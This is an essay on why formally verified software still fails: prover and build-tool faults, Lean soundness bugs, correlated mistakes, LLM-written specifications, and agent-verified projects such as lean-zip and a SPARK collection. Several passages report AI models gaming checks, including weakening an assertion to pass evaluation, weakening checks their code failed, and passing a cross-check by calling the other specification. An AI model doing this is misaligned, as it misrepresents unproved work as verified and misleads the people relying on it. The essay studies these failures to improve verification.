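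The example about ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, is less convincing. ChaCha20 repeatedly rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. hax's F* library declares rotation as an axiom without describing its result. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* argues that a version with rotations of 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would verify identically. That is true if the proof shows only that the code never crashes. If the specification instead uses the same rotation function with the correct amounts, the proof of the faulty version fails, because F* cannot prove that rotating by 15 places gives the same result as rotating by 16.

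F* fully accepted three of the five programs. It rejected the other two, which contained while loops, because of a limitation that Symbolic Software describes as unrelated to the demonstrations. The default setting hax gave these loops also makes it impossible to prove anything about what they do. Developers who use hax often admit modules with such loops, which leaves the code unproved. Symbolic Software accepts that hax works properly for much other code, such as loops with fixed bounds. It also confirmed in its own tests that F* rejects code that violates a postcondition.

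Hax's maintainers were told about the while-loop setting before the paper was published, and the paper says they can fix it by changing one line. Cryspen does not appear to have published a reply. Bhargavan had already named hax in February as one of the tools that need careful review and testing.

Developers can avoid trusting such a translation by verifying the compiled program. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this for libsignal, the code behind Signal's encryption. Their AI agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the machine code. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor descriptions. Other projects still verify the source code and state the limits of that approach. For example, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) lists trusted axioms among the inputs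 to its proofs. It also notes that, for one library, the proofs cover only the portable version of the code, not the versions that use instructions like AVX2.

### A crashed prover that counted as success

A tool can also report that it has checked a proof when it hasn't. Fonseca and colleagues found three tool bugs, all in the software around IronFleet, and two of them together made every program pass verification.

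IronFleet's developers used a build program called NuBuild, which ran the Dafny verifier on each source file and read its output. Dafny relied on a prover called Z3. If Z3 crashed, Dafny printed its usual summary, with a count of errors, followed by a separate message about the crash. The count included only errors that Z3 had found, so it was zero if Z3 never ran. NuBuild read only the summary, so it reported success. It even accepted and built programs that asserted "false".

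The researchers noticed because the copy of Z3 supplied with IronFleet, a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries, could not start. This second bug was especially dangerous alongside the first because nobody saw a warning and the build took about as long as usual. The problem could also have appeared intermittently. NuBuild could distribute its work across many machines, and if one ran out of memory and killed Z3, the files Z3 was checking would have passed.

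In the third bug, a user who interrupted Dafny on Linux or macOS got a report that the files had verified. A component called Boogie was written to handle one kind of error from the prover, and the interruption caused another. In this case Dafny did not go on to build the program.

The developers fixed all three bugs. The NuBuild fix only required checking for the crash message before reading the summary. None of the bugs was in the part of the tools that reasons about proofs. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that tools treat any unexpected error as a failed verification.

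### Random tests for verification tools

Donaldson (2026) describes several efforts to find deeper faults by fuzzing the tools with large numbers of random inputs. Csmith, the random program generator that exposed bugs in CompCert, also led developers to fix fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. Frama-C in turn exposed bugs in Csmith by finding undefined behaviour in generated programs that were supposed to have none. Other researchers have fuzzed Dafny's verifier and compiler. Compiler bugs are particularly troublesome for Dafny users because they can introduce errors after the verifier has accepted the source code.

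Donaldson and colleagues also tested commercial tools that hardware companies use to check that a circuit matches a reference program. Their fuzzer, Equifuzz, generates complicated designs that are known to be equivalent to simple ones. If a tool reports that two equivalent designs differ, it has failed to prove something true, which is inconvenient but safe. However, the report often includes a wrong value for the design's output. When the researchers then used the tool to check whether the design computes that value, it often proved the false statement that it does.

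Equifuzz found both kinds of error in major commercial tools, and the vendors fixed them. Even so, Donaldson is not convinced that bugs in verification tools are as dangerous as people fear.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean's checker turned out to be unsound in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof and reported that it used no axioms. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each proof, skipped a necessary check on certain definitions of data types. This made it possible to prove any statement, such as 0 = 1.

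Three days after the disproof appeared, another user traced it to a bug in the kernel. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, submitted a fix the same day, and it was in the next day's test version. Brossard warned on 2 August that no stable release yet contained the fix. The bug had affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

A second bug was outside the kernel. Lean can evaluate an expression by its mathematical definition or by running compiled code, and for one operation on text the two methods gave different answers. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this mismatch to derive a contradiction, from which any theorem can be proved. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days. Users could already detect a false proof of this kind, because Lean's list of the axioms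 it used included an extra one representing trust in the compiler.

The axiom list did not expose the first bug, and neither did Nanoda, an independently written checker that also accepted the Collatz proof. A second checker can't reveal a mistake it shares with the first. Trail of Bits still recommends more work on alternative checkers, which seems sensible because an attacker then has to find a flaw that all of them share.

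### How often the tools are to blame

None of these tool faults is known to have put a wrong program into use. IronFleet's build would have accepted a faulty server, but Fonseca and colleagues found no incorrect behaviour that it had let through. The false Lean proofs were demonstrations that had to be constructed deliberately.

Unproved code has a much worse record. It made Signal fail to decrypt messages, lost data in FSCQ and caused all six wrong-code bugs that Csmith found in CompCert. Specifications fall in between. Notional Finance's vacuous rule hid a real vulnerability. Bhargavan reports that in nine years of using HACL*, its developers twice found mistakes in the high-level specifications and had to change the code as well as the proofs. This suggests that F* had accepted incorrect code. Bugs in HACL*'s unverified C stubs were more common than these specification mistakes.

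The ranking is less certain than these examples make it look. Fonseca and colleagues did not examine the cores of the proof tools, and few researchers check whether a released program passed verification because of a tool fault. Some cases are hard to assign. GitLab lists another fault in libcrux's signature verification, in the AVX2 version, and it isn't clear whether a proof covered that code.

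The failures involving NuBuild and libcrux's build file are also hard to classify as either a faulty tool or an unproved program. NuBuild ignored a crash by accident, while libcrux's developers had chosen to skip slow proofs. Both builds succeeded without a proof, and neither required a bug in the checker's logic to do so.

The past record may also be a poor guide to deliberate attacks. An honest developer is unlikely to stumble on a proof that exploits a flaw in Lean's kernel, but someone who wants a false theorem accepted can search for one. After the Collatz proof, de Moura predicted that such exploits would keep happening because AI systems are very good at finding them.

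## The argument from human projects to specifications written by language models

People wrote nearly all the specifications whose bugs the earlier sections describe. Language models now write specifications too, often together with the code and the proof. To predict from the human record how these will fail, one needs an argument like this:

1. Experts left bugs in the trusted parts of verified systems, even when those parts were small and the experts had read them carefully.
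2. The main causes were that nobody had written down the full intention, and that no proof checks the text of a specification or an assumption. Both causes remain when a model writes the specification.
3. Human projects had protections that become weaker when models write many specifications.

If the premises hold, most of the remaining defects in software that language models write and verify should be specification bugs or faults at the verification boundary.

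Part of this conclusion is true by definition, because any remaining fault must lie in the trusted computing base. The argument is informative only if we can also use it to predict how many faults there will be, or how they will divide among the specification, the assumptions, the unverified code and the checking.

### Where researchers looked for bugs

The researchers who found that experts left such bugs searched some places more thoroughly than others. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and acknowledge that they may have under-represented bugs in the rest of the trusted computing base. Kobeissi's audit method begins with the modules that a build leaves unproved, so it is more likely to find faults outside the proofs.

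Two searches went against this bias by targeting verified code. Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs, and Csmith tested CompCert's optimizing stages. Neither found a bug in that code, which is better evidence of where faults lie than a long list of shim bugs.

The samples are small as well, and researchers are probably less likely to publish an audit that found nothing.

The studies may undercount specification bugs, because a shim bug can crash the server during testing, whereas a weak specification has no visible effect until somebody writes wrong code that it allows. The counts also aren't rates, so eleven shim bugs and two specification bugs don't show that a shim is five times as likely to be wrong as a specification.

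The premise still holds, because it requires only that experts left bugs in these places. But the evidence from human projects cannot justify the word "most" in the conclusion, let alone a percentage.

### Causes that do not depend on the author

A request in English leaves things out no matter who turns it into logic. A model asked to remove duplicates from a list must choose between the same two readings as a programmer, and a proof checker will accept a specification of either.

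A sensible theorem about a program can still leave much of the program's behavior unspecified. In a talk, Lean's developers describe how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, provided the data fits within a size limit. A "compressor" that copied its input unchanged could satisfy this theorem, and so could a pair of routines using a private format that no other program can read. Both are unlikely here because the converted library also passed a test suite.

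Other human mistakes were slips. Someone at Cryspen multiplied x by itself instead of by y, and CompCert's developers had to keep lists of registers consistent by hand across two files. A model may well make fewer slips, or catch them when it rereads the file, so the second premise is more convincing for missing intentions than for mistyped formulas.

### Two mistakes that have to match

One protection in human projects is easy to quantify. Fonseca and colleagues pointed out that a bug in verified code requires two matching mistakes, one in the specification and one in the implementation. This protection applies only to verified code, since a single mistake in a shim is enough to cause a bug.

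The numbers in this example are fictional. Suppose a system has 1,000 verified modules. The code is wrong in 10% of them, and the specification fails to catch a wrong module 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, about 5 modules, or 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05), are wrong and still pass.

Now suppose that one misreading of the request often produces both wrong code and a specification that matches it, so that the specification misses half of the wrong modules. Then 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of all modules are wrong without the specification catching the error.

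| | Modules with wrong code | Share that the specification misses | Wrong modules that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 100 of 1,000 | 5% | 5 |
| Shared misreadings | 100 of 1,000 | 50% | 50 |

The code is no worse in the second case, but ten times as many faults get through.

Shared misreadings also change where the faults lie. If the system also has 50 unverified modules and 10% of them are wrong, they add five faults in either case. Modules that passed verification then contain five of the ten remaining faults if mistakes are independent, but 50 of 55 if misreadings are shared. The human record, in which shim bugs outnumber specification bugs, could therefore be a poor guide to their ratio when language models write the specifications, even if the argument is right about their total.

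Human teams can also make the same mistake in the code and the specification, since the same people often write both. This protection is weaker with models only if models do this more often than people do.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers have faced a similar problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

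Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. The published statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such tests.

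About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons agree in exact arithmetic, but not at the programs' limited precision. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical methods, not the requirements document, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. If they are right, clearer requirements would not have prevented the shared mistakes.

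The experiment used one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems with extremely low failure rates.

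*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents in place of students. The study used five agent systems, models from several companies and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of these never failed in the main run. On 429 tests, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 such tests expected if the programs had failed independently.

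It is misleading to compare that excess with the larger one in 1986, because one program failed 10,469 times and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures expected. Among programs in the same language, coincident failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

Most of the shared failures came from a mistake in geometry. The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. If the permitted radius is 8, the points fit, but the faulty program reports that they don't. A specification with the same mistake would let this program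 pass.

Shared mistakes are common in other tasks too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models, even from different companies, shared more of their errors. As models become more accurate, their remaining mistakes may therefore be harder to catch by asking another model.

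Few studies compare models with people, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does so for forecasting. The errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This supports the idea that models share mistakes more than people do, though forecasting is very different from writing postconditions.

### When a model's specification follows the wrong code

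None of those studies paired a specification with a program. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They gave three models a written requirement and a wrong program, without saying it was wrong, and asked for a specification to check the program against the requirement. Because the program was wrong, a specification that matched the requirement would make the proof fail.

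GPT-5.5 wrote 33 specifications that let a wrong program pass. Wang and colleagues classified six of them as merely too weak. The other 27 described what the program did instead of what it was required to do.

Across all the programs, between 5% and 17% of the valid specifications let a wrong program pass, depending on the model. These figures make the specifications look better than they are, because the prover also failed on most of the correct programs, so it rejected many wrong ones for reasons unrelated to their faults. Programs without branches or loops give a fairer test, since the prover verified about two thirds of the correct ones. For these programs, between 13% and 43% of the valid specifications let the wrong program pass, a range that lies between the fictional 5% and 50% used above.

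The experiment still matches the argument only loosely. People had written the wrong programs, the models could see the code, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. The experiment shows that a specification can pick up a mistake from code its author reads, but not how often a model that writes both the program and the specification will misread the request the same way in both.

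There is also evidence that the mistakes a model makes in describing a problem often differ from those it makes in the code. *ORSMT* (2026) examined answers in which a model had written a mathematical description of an optimization problem and then code to solve it. Of the 951 pairs that could be compared in full, 546 had a restriction in the code that was missing from the description, 415 had one in the description that was missing from the code, and some had both. If a specification and its program differed like this, the proof would usually fail and reveal the difference.

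### Cross-checking several specifications

Models can write several specifications of the same program and compare them, which few human teams could afford to do. Results from N-version programming suggest that this would help. When Ron and colleagues grouped their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. A similar reduction would leave about 17 of the 50 wrong modules in the fictional example, which is still more than three times the number expected if mistakes were independent.

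In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and found a smaller benefit. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Shared failures were more common on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Edge cases are also easy to forget when writing a specification.

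*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested cross-checking on formal statements of the numerical conditions for joining a clinical trial, such as age limits. One model wrote the conditions as a Dafny specification, and another wrote a method that had to agree with it. When both received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text, 50 of 52 methods passed at the first attempt. This is weak evidence that the facts were right, because neither model was given the text.

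Agreement fell sharply when each model read the original text. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini agreed in 59% of cases, and the most advanced pair of models agreed in 34%. For the two copies, agreement was 79% for documents with up to three conditions but 15% for those with eight or more. Some of the disagreement may be due to the instructions, which told one model to read the text literally and the other to consider its intention. In one case, a model passed the check by calling the other's specification from inside its own method, so the check compared the specification with itself.

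A disagreement is useful because it points to a passage with two possible readings. Somebody who knows what was intended still has to choose between them, and this could be necessary for almost every long document.

Agreement among models is harder to interpret, because they can make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. A project that accepted every specification on which its models agreed would also accept any misreadings they shared.

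### Cheap tests and public standards

Testing the trusted parts now takes much less work, which weakens the argument mainly at the boundary between verified code and the code around it. *Happiness U-Curve* (Kim, 2026) describes an authorization system whose developers had verified the core logic and then tested their assumptions about the surrounding code with about 80 handwritten checks. A tool that generated well-formed inputs for these tests reduced the work of building the test engine by 75% and found 28% more problems before release than a hand-coded generator did. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues more generally that finding exploitable flaws no longer requires scarce expertise.

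Agents can also fail to test the behavior that matters. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75% of the failed runs it examined, the agent had either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do, or had tested a helper or a stand-in for the real component. This figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents' tests are inadequate overall. But testing with stand-ins can hide bugs at the boundary between verified code and its environment. For example, a stand-in for the network that never duplicates a packet would have hidden Chapar's bug.

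Even so, testers can run a shim and easily recognise a crash, while a specification has no such obvious sign of failure. Testing that takes little effort should therefore remove boundary faults faster than specification bugs.

Models also know published standards well, which should help with mistakes like the wrong rounding constant in libcrux, which anyone can check against the ML-KEM standard. Expert guidance can also help. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) gave an agent prepared instructions for verifying doubly linked lists, in which each item points to both its neighbours. With these instructions, the agent could write strong specifications that relied on few unproved assumptions.

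Knowledge of standards helps less when a specification omits a property that users expect but no document requires, as in the dispute over IronFleet. Models also do not always apply what they know. For example, many agents got the smallest circle around three points wrong, although the problem is ordinary geometry.

### What human review was worth

One objection is that human review was never strong, so a project loses little by doing without it. The record of human projects directly supports the premise. Readers missed the vacuous checks in Chapar and at Notional Finance. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 80 flawed reference specifications in a benchmark for Lean. Of these, 48 had mistakes in the logical encoding, such as "P and Q" where the author needed "if P, then Q".

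This objection is partly right, and the third premise should depend less on reviewers' skill. Even with poor review, a human project has an author who usually knows what the system is for and colleagues who may understand it differently. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who did not write a specification write its tests, because this adds a separate view. A second copy of the same model is a weaker substitute for such a person.

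Review also takes time, and the volume of text is growing. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced 11,533 candidate specifications for 2,045 programs. In the study by Amaral and colleagues, one person examined 284 changed programs in eight hours. At that pace, reading all the candidate specifications would take about 325 hours, or eight working weeks. Nobody has to read them all, because the pipeline makes problems for testing and training provers, but a company that produced specifications at this rate for its own software would need to.

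People can still read the statements that matter most. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), a person reviews the statements the model must prove and guides the strategy, while the model works on the proof. This division of labour is sensible as long as the important statements remain few and short.

### Weakening the specification until the proof passes

Sistany writes that proof obligations "must either be discharged or the specification weakened". A developer facing a failed proof and a deadline is tempted to weaken the specification. A language model can do the same, but it can try many versions in an hour, and each change may look like an ordinary repair.

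*LiveFMBench* (2026) reports a case where a model weakened an assertion, apparently to pass the evaluation. This need not be the usual cause of weak specifications, since a model can also write one without any pressure to pass the prover. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures in Dafny and found that 60 were weak specifications, while trivial cheating was much less important.

Repeated repair can make specifications worse, though. Wang and colleagues let models revise their specifications over several rounds, using the verifier's feedback. For correct programs, this helped all three models. For wrong programs, the number of faithful specifications GPT-5.5 wrote peaked after the first round of repair and then fell. The feedback shows that the code and the specification disagree, but not which is wrong.

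One remedy is to finalize the specification before anyone attempts the proof. The pipeline that produced the 11,533 specifications does this, then tries to prove or refute each one. A project could also require a person to approve any later change to a specification. This would prevent unnoticed changes to the specification when a proof fails, but it would not correct a misreading that was there from the start.

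### Four predictions

The argument supports predictions about the pattern of the remaining faults, but it is too weak to predict their number. The four predictions below apply to confirmed faults in software that developers present as verified and for which models wrote most of the specifications. Their thresholds are judgements, chosen so that evidence could contradict the predictions.

1. At least three quarters of the faults will lie in specifications, environment assumptions or unverified code. This prediction fails if more than a quarter come from the checking, for example from a tool that accepts a false proof or an axiom that nobody examined.

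2. Among specification bugs in finished projects, those that let a wrong program pass will be at least twice as common as those that only rule out a correct one. A specification that repeats a misreading does both, and counts as letting a wrong program pass. The reason for the imbalance is that an excessively strong specification tends to block the proof.

3. The prover will give no sign of at least three quarters of the specification bugs, even if someone reruns every proof without skipping any modules. Faults like libcrux's decompression formula, which a full run would have exposed, count against this prediction. In addition, when someone corrects a specification, the proof will then fail in at least one case in five because the code contains the matching mistake. This was rare in the human projects, so a low figure would be evidence against shared misreadings.

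4. People and their tools will find more than half of the faults by running something, such as a test, a fuzzer, a second implementation or a deliberately altered program. This prediction fails if reading the specification and code, or investigating failed proofs, uncovers at least as many.

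## Faults found in software that AI agents wrote and verified

In 2026, several teams had AI agents write programs together with their specifications and proofs. Some teams published the faults they found, and an outside researcher tested one of the programs. These reports describe individual cases, so they can't show how often agents make each kind of mistake, but they show which faults remained after every proof had passed.

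### Who wrote what in the SPARK collection

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet describes how he had agents write a collection of security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for formal analysis. The agents started from published standards or a description in English. They wrote the preconditions and postconditions, the code, the tests and the hints that the prover needed. A tool called GNATprove generated the proof obligations and tried to prove each one, and the agents revised their work until the tool had proved them all.

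Philipp suggested strategies, chose between the agents' proposals and reviewed the specifications, but he wrote no code or proofs for the projects. The exception is a hash map, a structure for looking up stored values, for which a person wrote the code and the specification. Three of the projects took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees altogether. He estimates that this approach needs 20 to 40 times less human work than verification by hand, but he bases this on a single comparison with a junior developer.

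GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, but for most modules the proofs showed only that the code is free of run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow or reading past the end of an array. For a few modules, they showed that the code computes the right results according to a formal model.

| Module | Obligations | What the proofs established |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 34,820 | right results for hash functions, AES encryption and X25519 key agreement; for the rest, little more than no run-time errors |
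| Hash map | 5,039 | right results |
| TLS and chat client | 3,496 | no run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 2,696 | correct parsing of certificates and web requests; otherwise no run-time errors |
| IKEv2, for private networks | 2,039 | no run-time errors |
| SSH, for remote login | 1,190 | no run-time errors |

A large number of proof obligations doesn't imply a strong specification. Each array access or addition can generate its own obligation, so a program may have thousands even if none of them describes what the program is meant to do.

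The agents also sometimes weakened a check that their code could not pass, which the studies of bugs in human projects do not report.

### Two fields in the wrong order

When two machines open an SSH connection, they agree on a shared secret K and compute H, a hash of the details of that exchange. Each machine then derives the session's encryption keys from these values. The standard defines each key as

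HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id),

where ‖ joins two pieces of data, X is a letter that identifies the key, and session_id identifies the connection. The agent's code swapped two of the fields and computed HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id). Hashing the same data in a different order gives an unrelated result, so every key was wrong.

All 1,190 obligations still passed. The connection also seemed to open normally, because the key exchange and the server's signature depend on H, not on the derived keys. The fault appeared when the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, and the first encrypted packet decrypted to the wrong data.

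Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other would have missed the mistake, because both would have derived the same wrong keys. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. Testing the program against OpenSSH was better because other people had written OpenSSH.

The proof contained no error. Nobody had stated formally how to derive a key, so GNATprove had nothing to compare the code with.

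### An encoder that suited one version

FrodoKEM is a method for agreeing on a secret key, meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its encoder spreads the bits of a message over a grid of 64 numbers. The smallest version puts two bits in each number and the larger versions put three or four, but the agent's encoder always used two.

GNATprove confirmed that this code was free of run-time errors. The code also passed the official tests for the smallest version, which compare the program's output with published answers. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the fault.

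Philipp calls the case "A Correct Proof of a Wrong Specification", but he lists FrodoKEM among the modules proved only to be free of run-time errors and quotes no postcondition about the encoding. If a postcondition had required two bits per number, the specification would have been wrong, and a correct encoder for the larger versions would have failed the proof. If no postcondition described the encoding, even an encoder that filled the grid with zeros would have passed.

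One could distinguish these cases by checking what happened when the agent corrected the code. If the postcondition was wrong, the proof should have failed until someone changed the postcondition too, but Philipp does not mention such a failure. In Ada, "specification" also means the part of a module that declares its types and procedures, so the assumption of two bits could have been in one of those declarations without any postcondition about the result.

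FrodoKEM most likely had no functional specification, as was the case for SSH. The argument about language models depends partly on one misreading producing both wrong code and a specification that matches it, and a wrong postcondition in FrodoKEM would have been a good example. Without a postcondition, a single mistake in the code was enough to cause each fault, so neither is evidence that agents repeat their misreadings in the specification.

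Philipp thinks the human's main duty is to check the specification against the standard, but in both cases a test found the fault. A reviewer comparing the specification with the standard would have had to notice a missing requirement, which is harder than noticing a wrong one.

### What the lean-zip theorem requires

lean-zip is the Lean version of the zlib compression library mentioned earlier. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports that Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert the C code with little guidance. The agent wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that

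decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d

for every compression level ℓ and all data d smaller than one gigabyte. The size limit has nothing to do with compression. The agent needed some bound to complete the proof and picked one that was large enough. A later version of the theorem, in slides by Lean's developers, replaces it with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

This equation constrains the two functions only as a pair, so they can share any mistake that cancels out. Functions that copy their input would satisfy it. A theorem that an SSH client and server always derive the same keys would have the same weakness, and would hold even with the two fields swapped. For two signature schemes in the SPARK collection, LMS and HSS, the agents similarly proved that a signature made with a new key passes verification, which would also be true of a verifier that accepted every signature.

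No one could prove that a lossless compressor makes every file smaller. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a compressor that shortened every n-bit file would give at least two of them the same output, and nobody could recover both. People therefore have to judge how well a library compresses mostly by measuring it on typical files.

By contrast, a formal specification could describe the zlib format. De Moura reports two more theorems, one for the gzip format and one for DEFLATE, the compression method that zlib and gzip both use. These theorems have the same form and the same weakness as the main theorem.

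Stronger theorems may exist. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a set of instructions for AI agents, covers DEFLATE proofs that closely resemble lean-zip's, though it does not name the project. One theorem relates the compressor's output to a specific sequence of bits followed by fewer than eight bits of padding. Others show that appending bits to the compressed data doesn't change what the decoder reads from it. A decoder that copied its input would fail this requirement because it would return the appended bits too.

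If lean-zip contains these theorems, they rule out plain copying, but they still depend on a formal description of DEFLATE that an agent wrote. If that description were different, the same proofs could be about a private format.

The test suite is therefore the best evidence that lean-zip uses the real format. De Moura writes that passing it confirmed that the Lean version behaves like the original. That claim is too strong because the tests cover finitely many cases, but a library with a private format would fail any test that used a real zlib file. The project's GitHub page, kim-em's *lean-zip*, also describes its gzip output as compatible with the standard gzip tools.

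That page also introduces lean-zip as a set of "bindings", code that lets Lean programs call the existing C library. The page's examples call Zlib.compress, but the theorem is about ZlibEncode.compress. A programmer who copied the examples might well be running the old C code, which the theorem does not cover.

A proof about a compression format can establish more than that decompression reverses compression. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decoder moves between numbered states, and each state gives it one symbol of output and a range of possible next states. Together, the ranges for any one symbol must cover every state exactly once. In an example with 16 states, the five states for the symbol B lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove that the code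 always builds tables with this property and the right number of states for each symbol.

This theorem describes the format's internal structure, so a program that merely copied its input could not satisfy it. The proof covers every table, but it doesn't specify which state gets which symbol. A table with the symbols in different places could have all the proved properties and still decode real files wrongly. ImperialViolet also used the three sample tables in the Zstandard standard as tests, which check those tables completely, including the order of the symbols.

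### 105 million runs of lean-zip

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, a researcher at the Basis Research Institute whose doctoral thesis was on maintaining verified software, tested lean-zip for security faults. She describes the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. She first removed the theorems, documentation and connections to the C library, then gave the code to a Claude agent. She did not tell the agent that the program was verified, because knowing this might have made it give up early.

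The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They fed the program 105,823,818 inputs while other tools checked for memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found four inputs that crashed the program. Gopinathan traced the crashes to two faults outside that code.

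One fault was in the part of lean-zip that unpacks ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary unzip program checks the number first.

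The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, so larger results wrap around and start again from zero. If the size recorded in a file was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum came to 23. The runtime set aside about 23 bytes and then copied data from the file into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a five-line program could reproduce it. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan published her account.

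Neither fault contradicts the proof, as Gopinathan acknowledges. The parser was never verified, and proofs about Lean functions assume a working runtime. Her title arguably suggests a failure of verification that she did not find. Still, anyone who opens a hostile archive with lean-zip runs the parser and the runtime along with the verified functions, and Gopinathan was responding to announcements that presented the library as proved correct. Her result is also a success for the verified part, and she compares it to CompCert, where random testing found wrong-code bugs only in the unverified front end.

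The 105 million fuzzing runs support the choice of language more than they support the round-trip theorem. The tools she lists detect crashes and memory errors, so they would not have detected a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes. Lean's type system also prevents most memory errors, whether or not a programmer proves anything about compression. The agent, which had no information about the proofs, credited the type system.

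### Mistakes that reviews and proofs exposed

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified checkers for solvers. A solver can have bugs, so the checker examines the evidence for each of the solver's answers. Humans and independent reviewers went through every specification. The reviewers constructed concrete counterexamples that revealed defects the agents' own tests had missed, both in specifications and in trusted code. Some of the defects were in the published standards.

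One review found a spurious proof that had got through at the unverified interface between the checker and the rest of the software. Even when a checker reaches the right verdict, unverified code can print the wrong one, so *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* recommends verifying the output code. It also acknowledges that no human read the trusted parsers, which turn the solvers' files into data for the checkers. A fault in these parsers could resemble the one in lean-zip's archive parser.

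A proof can expose a mistake if it connects the faulty statement to something else. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes a refinement proof for a processor that carries out instructions in a different order from the program. The specification is a simpler machine that follows the program's order. When an agent extended the simpler machine with atomic instructions, which read and change a memory location in one step, it made each atomic write visible only after all earlier writes from the same core. The real design can make such a write visible while an earlier write to another address is still waiting. The specification was therefore too strong for any refinement proof to succeed, and the agent changed the rule.

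In the same project, an agent found a mistake in people's first model of the processor. The model lost information that the proof needed about reads from memory. Agents have also found faults in older code written by people. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that a proof exposed undefined behaviour in a widely used decompression library. If a program called the library with no input, the C code added zero to a null pointer.

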